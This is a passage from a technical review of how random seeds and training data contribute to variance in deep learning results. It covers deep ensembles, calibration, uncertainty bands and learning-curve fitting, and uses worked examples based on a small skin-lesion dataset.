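Using a single search reduces compute 51-fold but loses precision. It matched the ideal method on only one of the five tasks, the protein task, where Bouthillier and colleagues suspect the search had little effect. On the others, all 100 runs shared an error from the single search. In the notation above, this error adds σ_H² to the variance of the average, and increasing K or S does not reduce it. If σ_H² were 0.5, the standard error for 20 subsets with one seed would rise from 0.45 to 0.84. Two or three independent searches, each used for some of the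 subsets, would reduce the error and make it possible to estimate its size.

Chen and colleagues found a shared error of this kind by repeating an entire comparison. Using three seeds, they measured how much the order of two mathematics topics in training affected final accuracy. Three executions of the same protocol gave differences of −6.2, +1.0 and −1.5 points, and seed noise explained only about a quarter of the variance between them. This pair of topics exaggerates the typical problem, because they had first repeated it when its result did not hold up. Among the other five pairs, the median spread was 4.6 times smaller.

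### Individual predictions vary most when the seed changes

Jain and Bates seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that seeds cause most of the disagreement between networks about a single test example.

Their measure uses entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, which is zero when a network is certain and largest when it gives all classes equal probability. When confident networks make different predictions, the entropy of their averaged prediction is higher than the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the difference measures their disagreement.

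Jain and Bates separated disagreement due to data from disagreement due to seeds by creating 25 altered versions of a training set and training 25 networks with different seeds on each (for ImageNet, ten versions with ten networks each). The seed part is the disagreement among networks trained on the same version. The data part is the disagreement between versions after averaging the predictions of the networks trained on each one.

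Suppose, for example, that four networks estimate the probability that a skin photograph shows melanoma. Two networks trained on the first version of the data with different seeds give 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. Two trained on the second version give 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The overall average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673. The entropies of the two version averages are 0.611 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.652. The entropies of the four individual predictions have a mean of 0.560. The part due to the data is 0.673 − 0.652 = 0.021 and the part due to the seed is 0.652 − 0.560 = 0.092, so the data part is 0.23 times the seed part.

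Jain and Bates calculated both parts for every test example and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the size of the data part relative to the seed part:

| Training data | Examples | Data part relative to seed part, all examples kept | Same, some examples dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, a quarter | 12,500 | 0.22 | |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2,500 | 0.21 | |
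| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The seed part is larger in every case, even with 5% of CIFAR-10, and its share is probably larger than the table suggests. The average over 25 seeds still contains some variation due to the seed, which the calculation counts as variation due to the data, just as B contains σ_T²/S. This adds roughly 1/25 = 0.04 to each ratio, or 0.10 for ImageNet.

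The data part is largest relative to the training part on ISIC, which has the fewest examples. ISIC is also the only one of the four tasks where Jain and Bates trained just a small network on top of a frozen pretrained network's features, which leaves less room for seeds to matter. So the table cannot show whether scarce data or the frozen network raised the ratio.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seed, so their disagreement should not include the variation due to the data. On CIFAR-10, this disagreement was 0.98 times the variation due to the seed, or about 88% of the seed and data variation combined. On ISIC, it was 0.84 times the variation due to the seed, or about 51% of the combined variation. For a clinic with a few hundred photographs, the disagreement within an ensemble may therefore be only about half of the uncertainty it seems to measure.

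### Why the two findings are compatible

Bouthillier and colleagues averaged each network's score over all test examples, while Jain and Bates measured disagreement on each example. A new seed tends to raise some predictions and lower others, and most of these changes cancel in the average. But a training set with too few melanomas lowers the melanoma probability on most photographs, so these changes do not cancel.

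Suppose the score is the average probability on the correct class over 500 photographs. A new seed changes each probability with a variance of 0.04, independently across photographs. A new training set changes each with a variance of only 0.0044, which is 0.11 of the seed's, as on CIFAR-10, but its effects on any two photographs have a correlation of 0.1. The average of m quantities, each with variance v and pairwise correlation r, has variance (v/m)(1 + (m − 1)r). The seed therefore contributes 0.04/500 = 0.00008 to the variance of the score, while the training set contributes (0.0044/500)(1 + 49.9) = 0.00045, more than five times as much. The training set can thus cause most of the variation in the score even when its variance on single photographs is only a ninth of the seed's.

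The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and neither study measured it. The example shows only that the two results do not contradict each other.

The two studies also differ in their test examples. Jain and Bates used the same test examples for every network, so the choice of examples could not add to the variation attributed to the data. In the other study, it could and probably did. A comparison of approaches on a fixed test set falls between the two studies because it averages over examples, which gives shared effects their full weight, but does not count variation from the choice of test examples as data variance.

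Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data, but this advice concerns only variability. More data also improves the average prediction, and with 100 or 200 labelled examples the learning curve is usually so steep that this improvement is the larger benefit.

### Whether reweighting understates the effect of new data

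For their main results, Jain and Bates kept every training example and gave each a random weight in the loss, so that some counted several times as much as others. They never trained on fresh data. They justify the reweighting, a form of the bootstrap, on the grounds that it gives the correct answer as the number of examples grows, provided that the model can represent the truth and has a single best set of weights. They acknowledge that these conditions are doubtful for neural networks and that the guarantee is weaker with little data.

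There are two reasons to expect reweighting to understate the effect of a new training set. First, large networks can often predict every training label almost perfectly. Once they do, doubling the weight of one photograph has little effect, whereas removing it can change predictions on similar photographs. Second, reweighting cannot add new examples. A lesion type that makes up 2% of cases is missing from 13% of random training sets of 100. If the clinic's set lacks it, so does every reweighted version, and predictions for that lesion type will vary less among networks trained on those versions than among networks trained on fresh data.

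In the last column of the table, which tests the first reason, Jain and Bates drew examples with replacement, leaving out about 37% of them each time. The ratio more than doubled on CIFAR-10, rose moderately on AG News and fell slightly on ISIC. This fits the explanation, because the CIFAR-10 network was large and trained from scratch, while the ISIC network was small. But each training set also had fewer distinct examples, and networks trained on less data may vary more for that reason alone. So 0.24 could be too high for a fresh set of 50,000 images, and 0.11 could be too low.

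Even at 0.24, seeds cause about four times as much disagreement as data on CIFAR-10, so the conclusion holds there. It is much less certain on a dataset like ISIC, where an understatement by a third would make the two parts equal. The experiment on 5% of CIFAR-10 does not settle this because it reweighted a subsample instead of drawing new ones. A direct test would split the 50,000 training images into 20 separate sets of 2,500, train 20 seeds on each, and compare the result with reweighted versions of one set. This would take 400 short training runs, plus the runs on the reweighted sets.

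### Why varying one source at a time can mislead

Another difficulty in both of the large studies is that sources of variation can interact. For example, initial weights that work well with one order of the examples may work badly with another. Bouthillier and colleagues changed one source at a time and held the others fixed, and they warn that the resulting variances therefore do not add up to the total.

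Suppose the subset alone contributes a variance of 2.0, the seed alone contributes 1.0, and combinations of subset and seed contribute another 1.0. A team that keeps one seed and changes the subset measures 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, because every new subset also makes a new combination. A team that keeps one subset and changes the seed measures 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Adding the two gives 5.0, but the variance of a run with a new subset and a new seed is 4.0, because the sum counts the variance from combinations twice.

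*The FID Lottery* looked for this effect in image generators. It trained about 25 networks for each of four conditions and scored every network on ten sets of generated images. These are the standard deviations of the FID score between networks, for an average score of about 35:

| What changes between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Random noise that the training loss adds at each step | 0.336 |
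| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the examples | 0.221 |

If the three sources were independent and did not interact, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with everything changing would be √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) = 0.50. The measured value is 0.438, so the predicted value is 14% too high. This gap is too small to prove that the sources are not independent, although *The FID Lottery* takes it as proof. A standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has a typical error of about 14%, and the three single-source estimates add further error.

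A second experiment in the same paper is much more convincing. It combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of example order and training noise, and trained a network for nearly all 150 combinations. If the effects of these sources simply added, the ten initialisations would rank the same way in every pairing, apart from a little scoring noise, but agreement between the rankings was 0.41 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The best initialisation overall came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and most of the ten ranked in the top three in some pairings and the bottom three in others. Scoring noise cannot explain this, because averaging about 11 scores per network reduces it to roughly 0.05 FID, while the averages of the ten initialisations span 0.78.

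These networks all trained on the same images, so the experiment shows interactions among training choices but does not directly test the effect of changing the training subset. Still, if initial weights interact with the order of the images, they probably also interact with the choice of images.

If every subset gets its own fresh seeds, the nested grid handles interactions between subset and seed without extra work. The interaction varies between runs on the same subset, so it becomes part of σ_T², and the two variances still add up to the variance of a fresh run.

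Reusing seeds 1 to 4 on every subset breaks this, because any advantage that seed 1 has everywhere appears in all the subset means and does not average out. *Memory or a Clock?* analyses a design of this kind, in which every seed is run on every map, with separate variances for seeds, maps, their interaction and the remaining noise. With the variances from the example above, five subsets and four shared seeds, the average has a variance of 2.0/5 + 1.0/4 + 1.0/20 = 0.70 and a standard error of 0.84. The usual calculation from the subset means would give about 0.67. Fresh seeds lower the true standard error to 0.71 without extra training runs, so the skin photograph design should use 15 different seeds at each training size instead of the same three on all five subsets.

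## Using deep ensembles in the comparison

A team that trains networks with several seeds on each subset can form deep ensembles without further training by averaging the predictions of the networks that share a subset. The disagreement between these networks' predictions shows how much a prediction depends on the seed. The score of the averaged predictions is steadier than the score of one network, but it estimates the performance of M networks together rather than the performance of a single network.

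### What disagreement among the members measures

Suppose five networks, trained on the same 300 photographs with different random seeds, estimate a 0.68 to 0.72 probability that a lesion is melanoma. A sixth seed would probably give about 0.7, but a different 300 photographs might give 0.4. The spread among the five estimates doesn't reflect this because all five networks learned from the same examples. A deep ensemble therefore captures only the uncertainty that comes from the random seed, as Jain and Bates found.

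Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested this on an invented regression problem, which let them generate new training sets freely. They drew 20 training sets, trained networks from 10 seeds on each, and compared the variation in the predictions with the spread of a ten-member deep ensemble. The ensemble's spread reflected only the variation due to the seed and so underestimated the total variation. Every other method they tried also underestimated it, including ensembles whose members each train on a resample of the data.

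Ensemble members can also agree and be wrong. Where the true curve was hardest to learn, all the networks missed it in much the same way, so disagreement stayed low where the error was large. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates based on disagreement as lower bounds. In the extreme case, a network that labels every photograph benign whatever the seed has no disagreement and is useless. Lower disagreement therefore does not show that one approach is better than another, or less dependent on its training data.

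Some published "deep ensembles" are actually cross-validation ensembles, in which each network is trained on different data. nnU-Net, a standard tool for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, trains five networks by five-fold cross-validation, and researchers often reuse them as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 segmentation studies. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation networks. Disagreement between such networks mixes the effects of seed and data. It also doesn't measure the effect of data properly, because any two of the five training sets share 75% of their examples.

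Kirscher and colleagues then compared five cross-validation networks with a deep ensemble of five networks trained on all the data, using three datasets of 19, 89 and 749 images. Accuracy was almost the same, with the deep ensembles ahead by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 points on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and reference outlines. Their average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was lower by 2.6, 1.3 and 2.0 points. The paper also reports better detection of failed cases, but these improvements were small and none was statistically significant.

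The cross-validation networks each trained on only 80% of the data, so their worse calibration could come from having different training sets or from having less data. Training five networks with different seeds on the same 80% would separate the two explanations.

Mixing both kinds of variation makes sense when the only aim is a good prediction. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in an aerodynamics challenge, which trained eight networks on each of five splits of 312 simulations and combined the best. A study that compares approaches should report which kind of ensemble it used and not compare a cross-validation ensemble of one approach with a deep ensemble of another.

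### Why an ensemble beats its average member

For squared error, the gain from ensembling has an exact formula. Let f_m be member m's prediction for one test example, f̄ the average of the M predictions, and y the true value. Each member's error splits into two parts:

f_m − y = (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of f_m − f̄, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. This leaves

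average of (f_m − y)² = average of (f_m − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

The left side is the average member's loss. On the right are the spread of the members and the loss of the ensemble, so

ensemble loss = average member loss − spread of the members

Suppose two networks predict 1 and 3 and the true value is 2.5. Their losses are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Both predictions lie 1 away from their average of 2, so the spread is 1.0. The ensemble's loss is (2 − 2.5)² = 0.25, which equals 1.25 − 1.0. This only ties with the network that predicted 3. The formula guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss, but the best member can still match or beat the ensemble.

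*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same formula holds for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Accuracy has no such formula. In the skin photograph example, if the lesion is a melanoma, the three networks' Brier scores average 0.528 and the spread is 0.051, so the ensemble scores 0.477.

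The formula also predicts the effect of adding members. Let v be the variance of a prediction across seeds, averaged over the test examples. M members spread around their own average by (1 − 1/M)v on average, so the expected loss of an ensemble of M is

L_M = L_1 − (1 − 1/M)v

where L_1 is the expected loss of a single network. Two members achieve half of the possible gain, five achieve 80%, ten 90% and twenty 95%.

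Results from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, fit the formula closely. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured Brier scores of 0.464 for one network and 0.440, 0.435 and 0.432 for ensembles of 4, 8 and 15. The scores for one network and for 15 imply that v is about 0.034, and the formula then gives 0.438 for four networks and 0.434 for eight.

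Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) report in *How and why does deep ensemble coupled with transfer learning increase performance* that the benefit of adding members levels off at ten. They trained networks on brain scans to distinguish healthy people from people with bipolar disorder (832 people for training) or schizophrenia (933). Ensembles of ten achieved 84% to 92% of the gain in AUC that ensembles of forty achieved. The formula gives 92% for squared error, so the gain from each added member shrinks smoothly, with no special change at ten, and each team can choose where to stop.

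The variance v differs from σ_T², the training-driven variance of the score. If the network from every seed classifies 80% of the test photographs correctly, but a different 80% each time, σ_T² is zero and v is large. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks came close to this. Their scores were similar, but their errors on ambiguous images depended on the seed. A team therefore cannot infer from similar scores across seeds that ensembling will help little.

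### Why ensembles and single networks can rank differently

An approach whose predictions vary more between seeds gains more from ensembling. Suppose two approaches predict melting points. Approach A's networks are 2 degrees too high on average, and their predictions have a variance of 1 across seeds. Approach B's networks are only 1 degree too high on average, but their variance is 10. The expected squared error of an ensemble is the squared average error plus the variance divided by M:

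| Members M | Approach A | Approach B | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | A |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.0 | A |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Tie |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | B |
| 10 | 4.1 | 2.0 | B |

A clinic that will train and install one network should choose A, and a clinic that can run five should choose B. Both rankings are valid, but a paper that reports only one could mislead readers who need the other. The table also shows why M must be the same for both approaches. Comparing three networks of B with one of A would make B look better by 0.7, although the two approaches tie when both use three.

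The psychiatric study by Petiton and colleagues contains a small reversal of this kind. It compared networks pretrained on scans of healthy brains with networks trained from scratch. For schizophrenia, the pretrained networks had the higher AUC individually (72.76% against 72.51%) but the lower AUC in ensembles of ten (73.94% against 74.16%). These gaps are far too small to show which approach is better, because with 133 people in the test set, the standard error of a single AUC is about 4 points.

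For bipolar disorder, pretraining led by 3.5 points for single networks and by 2.5 points for ensembles of ten. Ensembling did not change the ranking, but it reduced the lead by more than a quarter because the networks trained from scratch gained more from averaging.

Ensembling can also widen the gap between models. *LoMETab* (2026), on neural networks for tabular data, lists scores for the phoneme dataset. The simplest kind of network scored 0.853 alone and 0.864 as an ensemble, while a ResNet scored 0.846 and 0.850, so the simple network's lead roughly doubled.

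Comparisons often treat approaches unequally when those approaches have built-in ensembling. *FTFM* (2026) compared large pretrained models for tabular data, first without ensembling and then with each model's own ensembling method, and attributed part of the models' reported performance to ensembling. The validation method can also bias a comparison. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, found that using one held-out validation set instead of cross-validation favours models that already ensemble.

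The best hyperparameters can also change with M. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very little for a language model. A large ensemble did better when each member trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. Such members overfit more, but averaging removes part of the damage. Choosing settings for the ensemble instead of for a single model lowered the ensemble's estimated best loss from 3.34 to 3.27.

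A team that will deploy an ensemble should therefore tune for the ensemble's validation score. If every trial trains a full ensemble of M networks, tuning takes M times as much compute. For most of their models, Kim and colleagues instead doubled the epochs and halved the weight decay that suited a single model. There is no reason to expect the same factors to work for 300 photographs, but searching a few settings near the single-network optimum would be feasible.

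### One ensemble per training subset

The procedure needs no new kind of experiment, only the predictions of every network in the grid:

1. On each training subset, train M networks with fresh seeds, and save each network's predictions for every test example. The scores alone are not enough to calculate an ensemble's score.
2. Average the M scores to estimate the performance of a single network. Average the M predictions and score the result to estimate the performance of an ensemble.
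3. Use the same M for every approach, and report both scores along with M.
4. Calculate the spread across the K subsets, with one ensemble from each.

The skin photograph design has three seeds on each subset, so it yields five ensembles of three at each training size. For the Brier score or squared error, three seeds are also enough to estimate the score of a larger ensemble. The team calculates the variance of the three predictions for each test example, dividing by 2 rather than 3, and averages it over the test set. To estimate the loss of an ensemble of five, it then subtracts 0.8 times this average variance from the members' average loss. No equivalent method exists for accuracy or NLL.

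Five seeds on one subset give ten possible ensembles of three, but these are not ten independent results. Any two share at least one network, and on average they share about 1.7 of their three. Assume that an ensemble's score varies approximately like the average of its members' scores. Dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10 then gives a standard error of about 0.12σ_T. But averaging all ten ensembles is equivalent to averaging the five runs, so the true standard error is σ_T/√5, or 0.45σ_T, which is nearly four times as large. This figure does not include the effect of the subset.

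Petiton and colleagues formed 100,000 ensembles of each size by drawing at random, with replacement, from the same 90 networks. An ensemble of 40 contains about 32 different networks, and two such ensembles share about 12. For the pretrained schizophrenia networks, the standard deviation of the AUC across ensembles fell from 0.63 points at ten members to 0.35 at forty. Some of this drop comes from overlap between the ensembles. All 90 networks were also trained on one training set and tested on one test set, so the figures measure how much the result depends on the seeds, not how an ensemble would do with another group of patients.

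Adding members cannot remove this dependence on the data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, show that the variance of an ensemble's prediction is

data variance + seed variance / M

They call their paper a preliminary draft because some of its other assumptions are too restrictive, but this formula assumes only that the seeds are independent once the training data is fixed. Scores behave roughly the same way. With σ_D² and σ_T² both at 2.0, as in the earlier grid, the score of a hundred-member ensemble on one subset has a variance of about 2.02. Training five members on each of five subsets takes a quarter of the runs, and the average score has a variance of 0.48.

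Ensembles with equal M can need different amounts of compute. If a network of approach A takes four times as long to train as one of approach B, the compute that trains five networks of A could train twenty of B. In the melting point example, going from five members to twenty would lower B's error from 3.0 to 1.5. A team with a fixed compute budget can report the equal-compute comparison in a separate table, but the main table should keep M equal. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether B won because its networks were better or because there were more of them.

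### Whether one larger network could replace the ensemble

An ensemble of five takes five times the compute of one member, and a team could use that compute to train a bigger network instead. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Abe and colleagues found that a single wider network matched an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks, both with a Brier score of 0.084. The two also improved predictions on mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains per image. Abe and colleagues found no benefit of ensembles that a suitable larger network could not match, including on images that differed from the training data, though they add that training such a network is not always straightforward.

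Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024), Ruben, Tong and colleagues study random-feature ridge regression, a model simple enough to analyse fully. They prove that one large model performs best for a given total size, although ensembles come close if their members are large enough. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) reports that deep ensembles perform about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights.

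The evidence with scarce data favours ensembles. Brigato and Iocchi (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets*, compared ensembles of small networks with one deeper or wider network that needed about as many arithmetic operations per prediction. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with ResNets:

| Training images per class | One deep network (110 layers) | One wide network (8 layers) | 20 small networks (8 layers each) |
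|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 32.1% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 51.2% | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| 250 | 63.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The ensemble beat the wide network by 2 to 4 points and the deep one by far more. Results were similar on most of the other datasets, which covered 100 object classes, house numbers and dog breeds. With ten house-number images per class, the ensemble did worse than either single network, but all three were close to guessing. On the 100-class task, its lead over the wide network fell from 3 points at 10 images per class to zero at 250. Brigato and Iocchi expect that on harder tasks a few larger networks, or one wide one, could beat many small ones.

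The networks appear to have shared standard optimisation settings, which weakens the comparison because large networks need more regularisation when data is scarce. When Kim and colleagues trained language models with standard weight decay, the models eventually got worse as they grew, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay for each size, raising it to about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, the loss fell steadily with size.

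Ensembles still beat these well-tuned single models. Extrapolated curves suggest that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grows, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-weight models would approach 3.34 as members are added. Three such models together already did better than 3.43. The members have to be large enough, though, because even an unlimited number of 150-million-weight models would do worse than a single model of unlimited size. The curves were fitted to only a few sizes, but repeating the single-model fit with three seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 gap between the two limits.

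*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found a similar threshold for image classifiers, where splitting one wide network into several thinner ones improved performance once the total memory budget was large enough. An ensemble is therefore a good first choice for a few hundred photographs, but it may not beat a wider, well-regularised network.

In practice, the team can include the larger network in the comparison as a separate approach, tuning it as carefully as the others and giving it the same compute as the ensemble. The other approaches still need equal M. If running five networks for every patient takes too much compute, the team can train a single network to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues did this with eight language models and kept 83% of the improvement in a model the size of one member.

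### Members that share pretrained weights

When every member starts from the same pretrained weights, the seed affects only the order of the examples, the augmentation and a few newly added weights. The members are more alike as a result, so v is smaller and ensembling helps less.

Petiton and colleagues examined this by blending the weights of two trained networks in 30 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measuring the AUC of each blend. When the two networks had started from the same pretrained weights, the AUC stayed high across all the blends. When they had been trained from scratch, it dropped between them, which means that the networks had reached separate solutions with worse ones in between. The AUC of individual pretrained networks also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.65 points for schizophrenia, against 2.1 for networks trained from scratch.

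Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found the same limited diversity among fine-tuned networks. Forcing the members further apart helps only up to a point, because members that move too far from the pretrained solution lose the benefit of pretraining and the ensemble gets worse. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that, with little data, members fine-tuned from differently pretrained networks can make a better ensemble than members that differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Such an ensemble uses more outside data, though, and is a different approach from fine-tuning one pretrained network with several seeds.

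A team that compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch should expect the gap to shrink when it ensembles both, as it did for bipolar disorder. It should also be careful with low disagreement among pretrained members. All the members share any mistake that comes from their common starting weights, such as ignoring a colour that didn't matter in the pretraining images, and their agreement can make a wrong prediction look confident and correct.

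### Calibration with little data

Ensembling always improves the Brier score relative to the average member, but it can make the predicted confidence less accurate. If one network gives a melanoma probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.3, the first predicts melanoma with confidence 0.9 and the second predicts no melanoma with confidence 0.7. The average melanoma probability is 0.6, so the ensemble is less confident than either network. This makes the confidence more accurate when the members are overconfident, as networks trained on little data often are, and less accurate when they are not.

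Rahaman and Thiery measured the harm on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained with mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Their measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tried fitting a single temperature to the averaged predictions on 50 validation images:

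| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 66.5% | 7.0% | 0.463 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.431 |
| Ensemble of 30, then temperature | 69.9% | 3.3% | 0.414 |

The ensemble was more accurate and had a better Brier score than a single network, but its calibration error was twice as large. Correcting the temperature after averaging reduced the error to less than half that of a single network. Accuracy fell slightly, probably because 50 of the 1,000 images were used for validation, leaving 950 for training.

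The order of averaging and temperature correction affects an ensemble's calibration. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, Rahaman and Thiery's temperature-corrected single networks had a calibration error of 2.1%, and averaging them raised it to 13.2%. Averaging first and then correcting the temperature gave 3.4%.

These results mean that ensembling can reverse a ranking based on calibration. One network trained without mixup had a calibration error of 20.7%, mostly from overconfidence, so averaging should help it, but averaging harms the mixup networks. The amount of training data can matter too. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compares methods for predicting the energies of atomic structures. A deep ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.10 with plentiful data to 0.20 with little, while one Bayesian method stayed at about 0.05.

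A team that cares about calibrated probabilities should therefore average the members' predictions first, then fit one temperature to each ensemble, and also fit one to each single network. The validation examples for this step come from the training subset and count towards n. With only 50 of them, the fitted temperature is imprecise. Across 100 different choices of validation images, the corrected ensemble's calibration error averaged 3.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a small difference in calibration between two approaches may come only from which 50 images were chosen.

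## Summarising performance across training sizes

The skin photograph design gives the team 15 scores per approach at each of six training sizes, plus the ensemble scores. Those 90 scores per approach are too many to compare by reading them, so the team has to condense them, first into a plot and then into a few numbers. Some common summaries don't show that two learning curves cross.

### Plotting the runs, the mean and a band

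The plot should show each run's score as a dot, with training size on the horizontal axis. A line through the average score at each size gives the estimated learning curve. The dots make it possible to see problems that the averages can hide, such as a failed run or scores that fall into two clusters. A logarithmic horizontal axis suits training sizes that double at each step, and Viering and Loog warn that a linear one can mask small but real gains.

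Most plots also shade a band around the line. Researchers use the same shading for several different quantities, so readers can easily mistake one for another. The earlier grid of 20 accuracies, from five training subsets with four seeds each, averages 72% and gives these bands:

| Band | Range | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 70.0–74.0% | What a single new training run is likely to score |
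| Middle half of the runs (25th to 75th percentile) | 71–73% | The same, without assuming a bell-shaped distribution |
| Mean ± one standard error | 71.3–72.7% | How precisely the team knows the average, at 63% confidence |
| 95% confidence interval | 70.0–74.0% | Where the expected performance at this size probably lies |

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, and the standard error measures how precisely the experiment estimates their average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments with software agents that learn by trial and error, explains that the standard deviation approaches a fixed value as runs accumulate, while a confidence interval keeps shrinking. The two ranges in the table match only by coincidence. With 20 subsets instead of five, the standard deviation band would still run from about 70% to 74%, but the confidence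 interval would narrow to about 72% ± 0.7.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, notes that biomedical papers report either the standard deviation or the standard error as a measure of dispersion, although only the standard deviation measures it. A band of one standard error is also hard to interpret, because its confidence level depends on the number of repetitions. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives 68% for large samples but 58% for samples of three. A 95% interval keeps the confidence level fixed by multiplying the standard error by a larger number when there are fewer repetitions, such as 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

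The number of repetitions here is the number of subsets, not the number of runs. For skewed scores, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends the bootstrap. This method resamples the independent units (here the subset averages) with replacement about 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages as the interval. Five subsets are too few for this, and the interval comes out too narrow. On the grid, the bootstrap gives about 72% ± 1.2, while the standard formula gives ± 2.0.

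Percentile bands make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but estimating the outer percentiles takes many runs. If a team runs an approach 15 times and shades the range from the worst score to the best, that range has only a 45% chance of covering at least 90% of future runs, even if all the runs are independent. Raising the chance to 95% takes 46 runs. With 15 runs, the middle half of the scores is about as much as a percentile band can show reliably.

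Rare failures can make any kind of band misleading. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of the runs of one learning method on a simple navigation task scored very badly. A set of ten runs contains no failure about 60% of the time, and the average is then too high and the bands too narrow. It took about 30 runs to get an accurate average.

The caption should therefore define the shaded band and give the number of repetitions. Yan and colleagues shade one standard error from 25 repetitions, while Turan, Loog and Tax (2026), in *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, shade two standard deviations. On the same data, the second band would be ten times as wide. With any band, overlap between two approaches does not show whether the difference between them is real, because the bands do not account for the subsets and test photographs that the approaches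 share.

### Fitting a curve to the errors

A fitted curve smooths out some of the noise and estimates performance at sizes the team did not run. Hoiem and colleagues model the test error as

e(n) = α + ηn^γ

Here α is the error that would remain with unlimited data, η sets how much error more data can remove, and γ, a negative number, sets how fast the error falls. Learning theory typically suggests γ = −0.5, which means that four times as much data halves the removable part of the error. They fit the curve in three steps:

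1. Estimate the variance of a single run at each training size n_i with their variance formula from earlier, σ_i² = σ_0² + σ̂²/n_i. They fix σ_0², the seed's part, at 0.02 in squared percentage points and estimate σ̂² from the runs.
2. Choose a value of γ and find the α and η that minimise the weighted squared error Σ_i Σ_j w_ij (e_ij − α − ηn_i^γ)². Here e_ij is the error of run j at size n_i, and its weight is w_ij = 1/(F_iσ_i²), where F_i is the number of runs at that size. With γ fixed, this is an ordinary straight-line regression on n^γ.
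3. Repeat for every γ from −0.99 to −0.01 and keep the best fit, after adding a penalty of 5|γ + 0.5| that pulls γ slightly towards −0.5.

They use a formula for the variance because a variance calculated from a few runs is too imprecise. With four runs, its typical error is about 80%.

Dividing the weights by σ_i² gives less influence to sizes with noisy results, and dividing by F_i stops the sizes with the most runs from dominating the fit. Hoiem and colleagues tested the weights by predicting the error at each size from the other sizes, for 16 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average prediction error was 1.04 points with the full weights, 1.10 without F_i and 1.21 with no weights. The benefit of F_i could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Dividing by F_i is a sensible precaution when the formula for the curve may fail at one end of the range,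 though it would waste information if the formula were exactly right.

A team with a small test set should not copy the value of 0.02 for σ_0², because Hoiem and colleagues tested on 10,000 images. In the grid with 500 test photographs, the variance from the seed was 2.0, a hundred times larger. The team can use its own estimate W instead. Neither 0.02 nor W suits an approach whose variance peaks at intermediate training sizes, as in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues.

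The method produces a 95% band around the fitted curve, but the calculation treats γ as known, so the band understates the uncertainty, especially beyond the largest training size.

### Error and data reliance

The three parameters are a poor basis for comparing approaches because very different combinations can describe nearly the same curve. Hoiem and colleagues fitted one network's errors on CIFAR-100 twice, once with γ free and once with γ fixed at −0.5, using only the three largest sizes for the second fit:

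| Fit | α | η | γ | Error at 100 per class | Error at 200 | Error at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ free | 5.68 | 259.29 | −0.41 | 44.9% | 35.2% | 27.9% |
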